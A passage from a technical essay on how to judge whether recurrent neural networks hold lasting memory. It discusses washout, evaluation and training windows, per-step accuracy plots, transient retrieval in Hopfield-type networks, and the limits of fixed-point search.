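Reservoir computing has a similar practice called *washout*. A reservoir is a recurrent network whose internal weights stay fixed while training adjusts only the output weights. According to *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025), researchers usually discard the first steps because the influence of the arbitrary starting state can linger. In a contractive reservoir, two runs with the same input and different starting states converge exponentially. If the gap shrinks by 5% a step, it takes 135 steps to fall to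 a thousandth of its original size.

Washout therefore works only if the network's state stops depending on where it started. Reservoir researchers rely on this property, but designers of a lasting memory want to avoid it. The attractor unit's state always depends on whether it started above or below zero, so no length of washout would remove the effect of the start.

The grace periods in cognitive-task networks, such as those in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, are meant to allow a slow start, which is almost the opposite of Brownell's reason for leaving out early steps. The code for these exclusions can be identical, so a methods section that reports only "we excluded the first k steps" omits the reason, which readers need to judge k. In the number sequences that Chen and colleagues used, the same exclusion would remove the only errors.

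### A long test made of short windows

A test can be longer than its evaluation window. *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (2024) describes two ways to test a network that predicts a system's next value. In a driven test, the network receives the true value at every step, so each prediction starts from a corrected input. In a free-running test, it receives its own last prediction, so errors can accumulate.

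A driven test of 10,000 steps is closer to 10,000 one-step tests than to one long test. It can estimate the one-step error very precisely, but it provides little evidence of how the network behaves on its own. The same applies to any memory task in which the input keeps supplying the answer.

### Training and selecting on the late window

Designers who know that late scoring catches decaying activity may be tempted to put the late window into the training loss. Many published networks are already trained in a similar way. *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics* (2024) multiplies errors by 1 while the network fixates and sees the target, by 0 during the delay and by 5 during the response. *Modelling chronic stress as excitation-inhibition perturbation in recurrent working-memory networks* (2026) multiplies them by 1 during the initial fixation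 and the decision, and by 0.01 during the stimulus and the delay.

With a multiplier of 0.01, an error repeated over 100 delay steps adds as much to the loss as the same error on one decision step. The target during the delay is also zero, so the loss favors zero output but doesn't specify how the network should keep the information. The loss in *Modelling chronic stress as excitation-inhibition perturbation in recurrent working-memory networks* also penalizes firing rates. Stroud and colleagues' after-go networks learned sequences under roughly this combination. That doesn't show that the chronic-stress networks learned sequences too, but their accuracy in the decision period is no evidence of an attractor.

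An evaluation window can affect the result even if it isn't used in the loss, because researchers also use scores to choose among trained networks. Brownell's search requires the learning and scoring windows to match. It also tests many candidates on a few trials, gives the survivors more trials, and checks the winner with a separate probe and full training runs.

These checks protect against a candidate that was lucky on a few trials. They protect less against one with lucky timing, because the probe also uses the chosen window settings. Suppose that 1 in 100 candidates produces a transient that happens to peak at steps 91–120, and that no candidate has a lasting state. A search through 200 candidates then has an 87% chance of including at least one such transient, and if it does, it will select one. Repeating the trial with the same window will give the same high score every time.

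Machine learning researchers usually address this problem by keeping some data out of both training and selection. For timing, this means keeping some time steps out. Designers could train on one set of delays, choose settings on a second, and report results on a third that includes delays longer than any in the other two. They can still require training and selection to use equally strict windows, as Brownell does.

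### Accuracy at every step

A simulation already computes the output at every step, so plotting the accuracy at each one takes almost no extra work, and readers don't have to trust the author's choice of window. A plot to step 150 would make the decaying pulse, the chain and the loop from the table easy to see, and the slow drift would appear as a slight slope.

Such plots can also reveal useful behaviour that a late window would miss. Clark (2026), in *Transient dynamics of associative memory models*, studied networks that store patterns in their connections, including the Hopfield network. If ξᵢ is the value that a stored pattern assigns to neuron i, and φᵢ(t) is that neuron's activity, the match between the network and the pattern is

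m(t) = (1/N) Σ ξᵢφᵢ(t)

where N is the number of neurons. In the classic version with on–off neurons, the stored patterns are stable only if there are fewer than about 0.14N of them, or roughly 140 patterns for 1,000 neurons. Above that limit the stable states vanish abruptly, and researchers have often taken this to mean that the network becomes unusable.

Clark derived equations for how the match changes over time in an infinitely large network whose neurons have graded activity. Even above the limit, a network that starts from a corrupted version of a pattern can come very close to the original before moving away, because its activity lingers in slow regions left by the old stable states. The same thing happens below the limit when the starting state is too corrupted to reach the stable state. Clark summarises this with "transient-recovery curves", which show retrieval getting worse gradually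 as the number of patterns grows.

With a late enough window, every one of these retrievals would count as a failure. They are failures only if no other part of the system can read the answer in time, and nothing inside the network indicates the right time to evaluate.

A plot of average accuracy can also hide differences between trials. If the plot is flat at 50%, half the trials may be right throughout and the other half wrong throughout, or every trial may be cycling between 60 steps right and 60 steps wrong, each from a different starting point. Researchers can distinguish these cases by counting the trials that are right at both step 100 and step 160, which would be half of them in the first case and none in the second.

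### Searching for fixed points

Researchers can also look for lasting states directly, without waiting to see whether the activity fades. Sussillo and Barak introduced the standard method in 2013. Let F be the rule that turns a network's state h into its next state when there is no input. A fixed point is a state for which F(h) = h, and the method looks for one by minimising

q(h) = ‖F(h) − h‖²

which is the squared distance that the state would move in one step. It works as follows:

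1. Record states that the network visits during ordinary trials.
2. Starting from each one, adjust the state to reduce q, leaving the weights alone.
3. Where q reaches zero, record a fixed point. Where it stops at a small positive value, record a slow point.
4. Calculate the Jacobian at each point to find out which small disturbances grow and which shrink.

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) started its search for fixed points from 10,000 states the network had visited. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* used six starting points for each of two rhythms and accepted a point as fixed if q was below 10⁻¹⁰.

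For the attractor unit, the search finds resting states at 0.96 and −0.96, where disturbances shrink by 83% per step, and an unstable one at 0, where they double. A short calculation also proves that the memory lasts indefinitely if there is no noise, which no finite window could establish. If x is between 0.5 and 1, then tanh(2x) is between 0.76 and 0.97, so activity that starts between 0.5 and 1 never leaves that range.

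Most searches are numerical, though, so they have to accept values of q close to zero. This tolerance works like an evaluation window. The unit that keeps 99.95% of its activity per step has a q of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ at step 120. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the search would accept every state the unit passes through as a fixed point, and the researchers might report a line of resting states. A tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ would reject the state at step 120. But it still allows movement of almost 10⁻⁵ per step, so the search would accept a unit that fades to 0.1 over about 230,000 steps.

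The search can also miss fixed points. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) tested an approximate search on a network with 17 fixed points, and the search generally failed to find them all with the same amount of computation as an exact method. The exact method works only for networks with low-rank weights and piecewise-linear units, and it can require too much computation as the rank grows. Failing to find an attractor is therefore weaker evidence than finding one.

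A more basic limitation is that the method may analyse the wrong part of the network's activity. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) describes the hypothesis behind the method, that the network's behaviour near its fixed and slow points explains how it solves the task. The Hartman–Grobman theorem supports using a linear approximation close to a fixed point where no direction is neutral, but it offers no such guarantee for activity far from one.

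Including slow points extends fixed-point analysis to some transients. In *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, slow points helped hold the memory during the delay, while the only true fixed points were at the centres of limit cycles. A search that kept only exact fixed points would have missed these slow points. Clark's slow regions are similar. Clark considers fixed-point analysis one of the most successful ways to understand recurrent networks, but still argues that transients need other methods.

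For the chain of 120 units, even slow points don't help. Its only fixed point is complete silence. The eigenvalues there, which normally indicate how much of a disturbance survives each step, are all zero. A single unit with an eigenvalue of zero forgets everything in one step, yet the chain carries its pulse for 120. The linear approximation isn't to blame, because the chain is exactly linear. Eigenvalues describe what eventually happens to a disturbance, and here the whole computation is over before then. If W is the matrix of connections, b the state just after the pulse arrives and c the output weights, the output at step t is

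c · W^(t−1) b

Calculating this for each step gives 1 from step 91 to step 120 and 0 everywhere else.
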